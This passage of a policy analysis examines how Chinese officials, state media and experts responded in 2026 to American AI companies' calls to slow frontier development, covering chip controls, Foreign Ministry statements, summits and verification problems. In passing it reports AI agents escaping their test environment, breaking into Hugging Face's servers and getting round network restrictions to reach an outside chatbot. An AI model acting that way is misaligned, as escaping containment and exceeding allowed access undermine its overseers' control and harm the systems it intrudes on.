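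Of the three experts, Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, but wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models, and openly sought a wider American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its product as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

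In the remarks Stan relays, only Xiang's "groundless" might refer to the danger itself. The other experts questioned Amodei's motives. Amodei could reply to Xiang that the controls would allow more time for safety, but the experts did not have to accept an American lead in exchange.

The *Global Times* is usually a poor indicator of policy, but this time it was publishing a ministry's position, so the hostility came from the ministry as well as the paper.

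### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

In mid-November 2026, days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the warning was that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect.

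The Chinese term is *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". In English, an intelligence explosion means that AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, faster than people can follow. The usual literal Chinese equivalent is *zhineng baozha*. *Baozha* is the word for a bomb going off, whereas *baofa* also describes the outbreak of an epidemic or a sudden surge. If the *Qiushi* writer meant the technical idea, the passage is about the same danger as the Beijing red line on self-improvement, and it applies to Chinese companies that want models to train themselves. If the writer meant a rapid surge in AI's abilities, ordinary regulation might seem enough. The clause about AI's own goals favours the technical reading, because a surge in useful products would not by itself give AI goals that people did not intend.

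Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Articles from that summer support his view. In June a sister publication of *Qiushi* had denied that AI had a will of its own, and in July the *Qiushi* website had presented extinction mainly as a worry of Hinton and Musk. A senior provincial official is far more likely to study *Qiushi* than an English column about a foreign petition.

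A more cautious reading is that the passage is the journal's own view and marks no shift in policy, and jacquesthibs says the article does not call for slowing down. Both readings could be right, since Sheehan's point is about the strength of the words and the outlet's rank, neither of which implies a decision. It is unclear who wrote the article. A guest essay would show that editors found the idea acceptable, while one from the journal's editorial department would be much closer to the leadership's thinking. A single passage is also weak evidence of change, because new positions in the Chinese system usually spread by repetition. Regular use of the same wording in Xi's speeches or in instructions to ministries would be much stronger evidence for Sheehan's reading.

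The article's timing allows another explanation. AI was a subject at the Shenzhen meeting, and a warning about shared danger could have prepared Party readers for some cooperation with Washington. The warning could still have been sincere.

### Risk arguments with and without chip controls

Much of this coverage fits the hypothesis that state outlets welcome warnings about AI that place no conditions on China, but reject warnings tied to chip controls.

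| Text | View of the danger | View of slowing down | Fit with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Daily, April 2023 | Possible risk to human survival | In favour | Fits |
| Gong, April 2023 | Possible risk to human survival | In favour | Fits |
| People's Daily interview, January 2026 | Catastrophe possible | Slightly slower | Fits |
| Yang in Qiushi's sister journal, June 2026 | Fear of replacement by machines is a misconception | None; wants China to seize the opportunity | Does not fit |
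| Zhong, July 2026 | Loss of control is real | Against refusing to develop | Fits in part |
| *Global Times*, 10 September 2026 | Reports an extinction warning | None | Fits |
| *Global Times*, 14 September 2026 | Mostly undisputed | Against Amodei's plan | Fits |
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Threat to human survival | No call for it | Fits in part |

The two *Global Times* reports are the best evidence because the newspaper, the month and the American company are the same, but the comparison is imperfect. The first report relayed a warning that did not call for any action, and relaying a warning is not the same as welcoming it. The second covered a plan that would have set Chinese companies back even if Amodei had never mentioned danger. A better test would be how state media covered a foreign appeal to slow down, made in the same months, that did not involve chip controls.

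Yang's essay is the clearest exception. He complained that foreigners control the supply of advanced training chips, but he dismissed fears about AI on separate, Marxist grounds, arguing that machines are products of human labour and tools for raising output. Anyone who accepts this argument will reject the case for a pause even from an organisation that opposes chip controls.

Zhong's commentary shows a flaw in the hypothesis, which does not separate the warning from the remedy. Zhong accepted the warning in full, though it came largely from Americans, and opposed giving up development, for reasons unrelated to chips. The *Qiushi* writer in November likewise described a threat to human survival without asking anyone to slow down. Chip controls explain why the *Global Times* became hostile to Amodei, but not why most Party writers who took the danger seriously stopped short of calling for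 a slowdown.

The effect on Chinese firms probably explains more. Two state newspapers supported the pause in 2023, when it would have restricted only foreign firms. By 2026 a slowdown would have held back Chinese firms too, and only one of that year's articles, the interview with Zeng, favoured slowing down. He asked for a slight reduction in pace and placed the heaviest duty on developed countries. All three texts in favour appeared before Xi asked in July 2026 for AI to run fast as well as steadily.

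## What Chinese officials said about slowing AI

In July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to press a stop button on AI. Zeng Yi spoke in the same debate.

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have halted training runs before anyone knew whether they were dangerous. By contrast, Zhang's stop button is for emergencies, when people notice that a system is out of control and shut it down. A company could train models at full speed and still satisfy him, provided it could switch them off.

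China's leaders have made open models part of their diplomacy, although a company cannot switch off a model once others have downloaded its weights. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Xi told the BRICS group of emerging economies that China would take the lead in setting up an open-source AI community for them, according to the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*.

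### What Amodei's essay asked of China

Amodei published his essay on pacing that same weekend. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his view that worldwide pacing needs cooperation from China, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". He also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, and wanted the chip controls to preserve the American lead.

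Pacing would favour whoever is ahead even without the chip controls. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind the Americans and both sides agree to work at half speed. The gap between their models stays the same size, but Chinese developers now need a year to reach where the Americans are today. Chip controls then slow the Chinese side further. Amodei was open about this aim and wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

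The same article, which draws on interviews in the *Guardian*, mentions analysts who already regard the export controls as a kind of pacing that the United States imposes on China alone. On that view, Amodei was asking China to slow down further when Washington was already slowing it down. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it sees AI as a core part of its sovereignty. Speaking to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its computing power.

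Amodei also had nothing to trade, because only the US government can lift export controls. Trump spent the weekend playing down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) ("China responds again on AI risk"), published by the Chinese nationalist news site Guancha, reported that Trump had described a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres and claimed that only China was pleased about it. Beijing's answers over the next two days did not suggest that it was pleased.

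### The Foreign Ministry's answers of 14 and 15 September

On Monday 14 September, a Reuters journalist asked the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, to comment on calls by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk for companies to slow frontier development, and on Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. In a three-sentence reply, Guo said that AI matters for the wellbeing of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of global governance. He did not mention slowing down or chips.

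The headline of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) uses "fear-mongering", which in English sounds like a rebuke to people who are frightened of AI. But in Chinese, Guo objected to people "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (*weixie xushi*), which could equally mean stories about China as a threat.

State media did not agree on what Guo meant by "AI threat narratives". The state broadcaster CCTV, in a summary carried by the business news service Yicai, said the question was about American companies calling China's AI a threat to the United States, and left out the slowdown. Xinhua's Chinese report printed the whole question, but its headline referred to "AI threat narratives", which could include warnings about the technology itself. CCTV's reading is more likely, because Guo paired the phrase with "confrontation" and "vicious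 competition", which both describe relations between countries.

After the next day's briefing, Bloomberg asked the ministry to elaborate on its response to the calls for a slowdown and to explain how China assessed AI risks such as the production of biological weapons. Guo's written reply appears in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*. This time he said that China takes the "inherent and secondary risks of AI" seriously and wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable".

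Guo's most informative remark, in the Chinese text that Guancha reproduced, was that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must keep it heading in a good direction, the more precisely they must judge how far regulation should go, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. This "the more this, the more that" form is common in Chinese official prose. Guo took the speed as given and asked for safety work to keep up with it, whereas under Amodei's proposal developers would adjust their speed to the state of safety work. Guo's remark about judging regulation precisely implies that regulation can be too strict as well as too lax.

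Guo did not answer the question about biological weapons, except perhaps through a general promise to prevent "abuse and misuse". He pointed instead to a new version of the national AI safety framework, which the authorities had published the day before. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, said the framework covers AI systems that improve themselves, and saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

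The two sides also disagree about who should write the rules. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) led with Guo's statement that no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own, and that the UN should be the main channel. Guo wanted all countries to take part from the start, whereas Amodei's plan would bring China in last, to join an arrangement others had designed.

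His alternative would be slow, because nearly two hundred governments would have to agree on any restriction, and most of the developers concerned are in two countries. A critic could fairly call the UN route a way to support limits in principle without ever facing one. But a Chinese official could reply that Amodei's order of steps also leaves any limit on China until last.

No journalist raised AI at the following day's briefing, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 16, 2026*.

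### What the Commerce Ministry was talking about

Reports of a second official reply are probably wrong. Stan, citing the *Global Times*, wrote that the Commerce Ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But the ministry's spokesperson had used nearly the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, in response to a US advisory. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency had issued it the previous day, accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported the reply in English. In Xinhua's Chinese report, the spokesperson called the advisory yet another proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI,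 monopolising computing power and suppressing competition.

The Associated Press also separates the two matters, reporting that the Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei and the Commerce Ministry to the advisory. A journalist may have found the Commerce Ministry's older remark in the *Global Times* article and mistaken it for a comment on the essay. *Global Times*' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributes the words "hostile" and "groundless" to an expert, not a ministry, so the newspaper's hostility to the essay is poor evidence of the Commerce Ministry's view.

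The answer of 9 September helps explain the mood in which Beijing read Amodei's essay three days later. The spokesperson argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, that American firms had distilled Chinese models in large numbers, and that Washington was using its security agencies to protect the interests of a few companies. The spokesperson also complained that some American AI companies wrote sweeping regional restrictions into their user agreements. An official who already believed that American firms and security agencies were working together would have seen the essay as confirmation.

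The spokesperson nevertheless ended by offering talks. According to the full text printed by the Chinese business paper National Business Daily, the spokesperson said that the large-model industry was at a critical stage, with risks appearing one after another, and that China and the United States should handle them responsibly as major powers. The spokesperson added that the two leaders had already agreed to a government dialogue on AI and that China was ready for "constructive and professional" discussion on equal terms, but would retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext to hold back Chinese companies. The word "risks" is vague and might include legal or commercial ones. Still, the ministry responsible for defending Chinese firms abroad chose to bring up shared risk in the middle of a trade quarrel.

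### Warnings from Xi and the state security minister

Officials also raised the dangers of AI without prompting from foreign journalists. Even Xi's line about the fine steed, in his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, allows for danger, since a horse that only runs fast may throw its rider.

Some time before mid-September, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, published an article on AI risk. ABC News quotes his call for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". Guo made a similar call to speed up safeguards a little later.

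It is less certain which risks the minister meant. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. The translation of Guo's reply of 15 September uses "security" where he balances *anquan* against development, and "safe" where he describes AI systems. An intelligence chief who writes about *anquan* may have in mind spies who use AI, foreign models that leak Chinese data, or systems that escape human control. Guo's term for loss of control, *shikong*, is much more specific, so his reply is the clearer sign that officials share the fear behind the appeals, although the minister outranks him.

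### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in the week before Xi visited Washington in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments still agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

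An incident channel becomes useful after something has gone wrong. If an AI agent tested by a Chinese company broke into the network of an American hospital, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers that July, officials in Beijing could tell their American counterparts that the intrusion was an accident, and the two sides could work on stopping it. Neither government would have to slow any training run to prepare for such a call. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told the *Guardian* that neither government seemed prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

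On 28 September a journalist asked Guo whether the new dialogue, which was closer in form to what the Americans had advocated, meant that China had changed its position on global governance, and whether it could provide an adequate framework. According to the *Global Times* website, Guo said that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking with the United States through the governments' AI dialogue. He did not say whether a two-country framework would be adequate. Two weeks earlier he had argued that individual countries could hardly find effective solutions alone, so accepting a two-country channel was a small shift, though he presented it as an addition to the UN process.

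Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. The only Chinese text on AI from that meeting is one sentence in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the government published on its website. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

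American officials and the press reported much more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a market news digest and a weak source, reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about a different agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

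| Subject | American and press accounts | Chinese government's record |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance) | Not mentioned |
| Superintelligence | Trump said they had discussed it with strong interest, without defining it (BigGo Finance) | Not mentioned |
| Military use | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Bessent) | No mention of the military; AI in general should stay under human control |
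| Regulation | Trump warned that it could hamper innovation (Euronews) | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks |

Xinhua's wording shows which points Beijing was willing to call agreed. Xinhua reported that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presented the sentence on AI as something Xi said the countries should do. Chinese summaries often leave out what the other side raised, so the guardrails may still exist. However, a government that wanted credit for a joint limit on AI had good reason to announce it, and the American accounts also differ from one another.

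Trump's remark about superintelligence is especially weak evidence. After the September summit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he may only have meant that they talked about AI. Xinhua was still using "artificial intelligence" in November.

Bessent's claim is the most specific and would be the most important if Beijing confirmed it. In November 2024 Xi had agreed with Joe Biden, then US president, that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An agreement about all military decisions would go much further, but it would restrict only how armies use AI and not how fast companies develop it.

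Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning against regulation in Shenzhen with Xi's appeal for human control. This contrast is hard to reconcile with the US Treasury official's claim in September that America could not pause because China would not. Xi had not offered to pause, but the Chinese record contains no sign that anyone asked him to.

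The dispute over chips also continued. Washington tightened export limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month that the new rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which is close to what Amodei had asked for in September. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

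### The danger, the slowdown and the terms

Someone responding to a proposal like Amodei's can dispute that the danger is real, that developers should slow down because of it, or that the terms are fair. The Chinese officials' statements look less uniform when these objections are considered separately.

| Statement | The danger | Slowing down | The terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun at the UN, July 2023 | Accepted | Wanted a way to stop AI in an emergency | None on offer |
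| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Implied | Wanted speed and steadiness together | None on offer |
| Commerce Ministry, 9 September 2026 | Accepted in general terms | Not at issue | Rejected American pressure on Chinese firms; offered talks as equals |
| Guo, 14 September | Unclear | No answer | Rejected |
| Guo, 15 September | Accepted, including loss of control | Wanted safeguards to keep up with progress | Rejected solutions from one country or company |
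| Guo, 28 September | Not at issue | Not at issue | Accepted talks with Washington alongside the UN |
| Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Accepted | Not mentioned | Proposed closer coordination |

None of these officials denied that AI is dangerous, with one possible exception. The phrase "threat narratives", used on 14 September, may have referred to warnings about AI, but Guo's reply the next day makes that unlikely. The officials objected mainly to the terms, meaning American control over chips and a process led by American companies. They neither accepted nor rejected the slowdown itself.

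An official would have good reasons to leave the question of pace open. The terms gave Guo enough reason to turn Amodei down without arguing about pace. A public refusal to slow down for safety would also have embarrassed a government that presents itself as the responsible party in AI governance, days before Xi was due in Washington to discuss the subject.

The silence is weak evidence of openness to a slowdown, though. When Bloomberg's question gave Guo a second chance to comment on slowing down, he described how safeguards should follow development. Xi's formula calls for speed, and The News International reports that the latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for growth and that local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Officials with such instructions would need a clear signal from above before considering a slowdown.

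Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg asked Guo whether China would consider slowing down if Washington lifted its chip controls. An answer of no would have shown that Beijing objects to the slowdown itself as well as to the terms.

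## The case Chinese advisers, scholars and companies make for and against slowing down

Chinese companies took a position on slowing down AI long before Chinese officials faced the question. Within days of the 2023 pause letter, leading technology firms had said they did not want a pause, according to a China Daily photo caption. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the internet security company Qihoo 360, also dismissed the calls, the South China Morning Post reported. The proposed pause would probably not have stopped any of these companies' own work, so they were rejecting a restriction on their competitors.

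By 2026 executives were talking more about chips than about pauses. In January, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026), people from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States. They blamed American export controls and said the industry lacked the resources to rival OpenAI and Anthropic. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing for permission to buy better chips. Six months later Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) described Chinese frontier models as almost on par with Western ones. Executives who want chips have a reason to play down their position, so the January warnings are a poor measure of the gap. They do show that people at the largest firms were asking for more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with asking to slow down.

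Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority. Several people in those conversations argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety. That could happen if a laboratory with few chips uses them all to make its models stronger, but the laboratory chooses how to divide them. A company that treats safety as compliance will probably slow down only if a regulator orders it to. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, is the only head of a Chinese AI company known to have backed a prohibition.

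### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei and Altman each published an essay about slowing their own work. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises both. Anthropic was using its six-week delay to protect its model weights, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei also wanted a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, and a US safety body with the power to block unsafe jumps. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed internal work "at a real competitive cost".

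Two days later, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which it ran with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported that prominent Chinese experts on a panel there responded to the two Americans. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives a full account of that report.

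Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, went furthest in arguing against slowing down. "Development is paramount," he said, and he opposed restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". He argued that regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy, but he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

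Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected that powerful figures with vested interests were setting the pace of AI, and wanted evidence and market forces to set it instead. He called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. He also wanted the law to require companies to report incidents.

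Xue Lan, who moderated, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. In January, China Daily (2026) had reported his list of three AI risks, which began with malicious misuse. His warning in Hong Kong, about what developers may not know, is closer to the fear behind the appeals.

Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. They also thought China could cooperate with Washington through the incident channel that Xi and Trump had agreed on in September. Gong said the two governments should first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents must be reported. The channel's status was unclear, and Treasury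 Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen in November.

Chinese state media left the dispute out of their coverage of the forum. Xinhua's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026) ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance") quoted Shen Xiangyang, who chairs the host university's council. Shen said that AI had moved from "what can it do" to "what should it do", and that principles now had to become clear laws, responsibilities and working standards. A report in the overseas edition of People's Daily, reposted by Legal Daily (2026), covered the opening speeches and mentioned Tsinghua's help in building more than 70,000 AI-assisted university courses. Xinhua could easily have quoted Gao if Beijing had wanted to use the forum to reject Amodei's proposals.

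Headlines about the panel also overstated the case. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) attributed Gao's words to "Chinese experts", and Kanchwala's headline called the speakers "leaders". Gao advises the government but does not decide its policy, and neither account reports Xue rejecting anything.

### Would slowing down leave China behind?

Gong had given his reasons at greater length in October, in *对话龚克* (2026) ("A conversation with Gong Ke"), published by the financial news outlet Caixin. The headline came from his argument that not developing is the greatest insecurity. He thought nobody could demand absolute safety and halt development until it was achieved. Instead, he thought engineers should build ethical rules into their designs and monitor models throughout their life cycles.

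American politicians make the same argument with the countries reversed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article, quoted Chinese experts who considered such remarks a sign of anxiety and zero-sum thinking. If that criticism is right, it also applies to anyone in China who opposes a slowdown for fear of losing ground to the United States.

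Two days earlier, the same newspaper had published Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, in which Chinese experts maintained that whoever wins the race cannot escape AI's risks. They were addressing Washington, but their point is also a good reply to the argument from rivalry. If an AI system that escapes control endangers the winner too, a lead would protect China no better than it would protect the United States.

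Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of technology and power, argues in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power over decades. Electricity transformed armies slowly, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. If AI follows that pattern, a country that pauses for six months loses little. Ding acknowledges that AI might differ if self-improvement speeds up both its development and its spread. In that case a few months could matter a great deal, but so would the danger of moving too fast.

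In *保安全还是保速度？* ("Protect safety or protect speed?"), an article for the business news service Yicai, Lü (2026) extended the laboratories' prisoner's dilemma to countries. On this view, China lacks assurance that others would slow down too.

### Can anyone check a pause?

In June 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the most detailed Chinese case against a pause. They were answering *When AI Builds Itself*, in which Anthropic warned that AI could be improving itself within two years. Their analysis, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), somewhat overstates the proposal. In the passage they quote, Anthropic favours making a slowdown or a temporary pause possible, which is not a call for an immediate pause.

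The Fudan researchers' main objection was that a slowdown would be hard to verify. Missile silos are visible, but companies can train models covertly in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. The researchers saw no agreed standards for checking and no independent body to apply them. Some of the work was also moving into secret facilities. On 1 May the US Defense Department had announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks.

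Anthropic's research head, Marina Favaro, and its co-founder Jack Clark conceded that verification would be harder than in traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026). Inspectors could still look for the physical signs of a large training run.

The Fudan researchers also thought AI changes too fast for a treaty. Arms control covers weapons that change little, while developers now update frontier models within months or weeks. The analysis cites Anthropic's figures, in which the length of tasks that models complete half the time had reached 12 hours and was doubling about every four months. If talks took two years and the trend held, that length would double six times, to 768 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, and the models would be very different from those the negotiators had first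 agreed to limit.

A treaty could avoid this by limiting the computation in a training run, or by requiring people to keep doing certain steps, instead of naming a level of ability. Neither rule would go out of date with each new model, but a computation limit would weaken over time because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

The weakest Fudan objection is that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups would escape a pause. Very few of them can afford to train a frontier model, and the 2023 letter deliberately exempted the rest. The objection would become stronger if training costs fell enough for small groups to build frontier models.

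### Who gains when everyone slows

In April 2023 Das accused Chinese supporters of the pause letter of wanting time to catch up. He cited American controls that kept the latest chips out of China and Baidu's recent cancellation of a public demonstration of its chatbot. By September 2026, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) had concluded that the American companies wanted to keep their market dominance. Its evidence was that they were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

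Both accusations could be right, because the proposals were different. Under the 2023 letter, developers above GPT-4's level would have had to stop while everyone below it could keep advancing to that level, which helps those who are behind. Pacing slows everyone equally and so preserves the leader's advantage.

Chinese companies had the most to gain from limits on their American rivals, yet the leading firms opposed the pause, which counts against Das's argument.

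The Fudan researchers gathered more evidence on Anthropic's motives. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and published its proposal three days later. On 9 June it released two stronger models. The researchers cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its AI and design offensive cyber operations. They also pointed out that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter. Lü added that strict safety standards favour companies that already have the computing power, data and legal staff to meet them, and burden start-ups, open-source projects and universities.

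Some facts do not fit this account. Altman had put off OpenAI's listing before the *Global Times* counted share sales among the signs of bad faith. The Fudan researchers themselves report that on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two new models, and that the company then withdrew the models from everyone. They joke that the administration may have read the pause proposal closely and decided to act first. Government intervention evidently does not always favour the firm that asks for it. The evidence does make Anthropic a poor broker between Washington and Beijing, but its warning could be both self-interested and true.

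Whether Beijing would accept a slowdown it could verify depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. The table gives two hypothetical rankings.

| Outcome | Beijing thinks the terms are fair | Beijing thinks the terms lock in an American lead |
|---|---|---|
| China races, the United States slows | Best | Best |
| Both slow | Second | Third |
| Both race | Third | Second |
| China slows, the United States races | Worst | Worst |

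The middle column shows Lü's prisoner's dilemma. Each country is tempted to race whatever the other does, but Beijing would rather both countries slow down than both race, so reliable inspection would make a deal worth signing. In the right-hand column, Beijing prefers to race even if it can check everything the Americans do, so better inspection would not help unless the terms of the deal changed.

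Beijing might move from the right-hand column to the middle one if AI were capped at the level of the strongest existing model and chip controls were suspended while the cap lasted. Chinese critics who complain that slowing down serves the leader could propose this, but none of those quoted here did. Washington would probably refuse, which would at least show which side objected to stopping.

### Limits on functions or on speed

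Gao and Gong both prefer rules about what AI does to rules about how fast it improves. Caixin's weekly magazine had taken the same position in a September editorial titled "Rather than call for slowing down, hold firmly to AI's safety bottom line". Rules against dangerous functions are attractive because they don't restrict harmless work such as medical research and better translation, which a speed limit would also delay.

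Xue's warning is the best reply. A company can obey a limit on functions only if it notices a dangerous function before that function causes harm. If the company cannot predict when a model will acquire one, it has to pause training at intervals to run tests, and pause more often if the tests are less reliable. A strict limit on functions would then slow development after all.

The aviation example supports this reply more than it supports Gong's position. A manufacturer may not carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, however strong the demand. Regulators can also ground aircraft already in service. China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, after the second of two crashes, and most countries kept it grounded for well over a year. Similar rules for AI would require a licence and allow for a pause, which goes further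 than the incident reporting Gong asked for.

Gong's appeal to the market has a further problem. American laboratories say competition prevents them from slowing down alone, so the market is already setting the pace, and a company does not pay for most of the damage an escaped system would do to others. His appeal to evidence is more promising, because evidence can justify slowing. On 1 October the website of People's Daily carried an article from *Science and Technology Daily*, *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) ("With frequent loss-of-control incidents, does AI need to slow down?"). It opened with OpenAI's announcement that it had suspended training of its newest model after an agent got round network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. By Gong's standard, such an incident should affect the pace.

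A few days before, the state newspaper Economic Daily made a direct case for slowing. *告别野蛮生长 AI降速并非坏事* (2026) ("Farewell to wild growth: slowing AI is no bad thing") argued that slowing is not stagnation, and that safety limits suited to AI's abilities do not work against industry. It appeared after Xi's July speech, when the state press had otherwise lost interest in a slower pace. But the commentary was partly about finance. Besides the American companies' plans, it discussed Chinese regulators' stricter review of stock market listings by robotics firms, which limits how those firms raise money but does not limit model training.

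### Is Gao's exception a red line?

Gao's two exceptions resemble red lines in that they are defined by a capability and do not depend on the pace of development. But a red line forbids something outright, and Gao spoke only of restrictions, which could be as mild as registration. He did not specify a test, a penalty or an authority to decide. His exceptions also overlap with the subject of Amodei's latest essay, which proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

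The wording of Gao's second exception also differs from the Beijing scientists' line on autonomous improvement. His exception concerns a system changing its goals, while the Beijing line concerns a system that copies or improves itself, or builds an equal or better one, without explicit human approval and assistance. A model that built a much stronger successor with the same goals, without anyone's approval, would cross the Beijing line but would not fall under Gao's second exception.

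Gao's first exception, for systems that exceed their original design, is hard to apply because developers do not specify a large model's abilities in advance. They train it and then find out what it can do. If every unspecified ability counts as exceeding the design, the exception covers almost every frontier model, and Gao would be restricting the whole industry he wants to protect. But if the design is whatever the company writes down afterwards, no model ever exceeds it.

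The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July left the environment that their testers had built to hold them, so Gao's first exception probably covers them. They did not rewrite their goals, since they were still trying to do well on the test. The most alarming incident of the summer would therefore fall only under the vaguer half of his rule. To turn that half into a red line, Gao's committee would have to say which limits a developer must declare before training, and what happens when a model breaks one.

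### Chinese scholars on superintelligence

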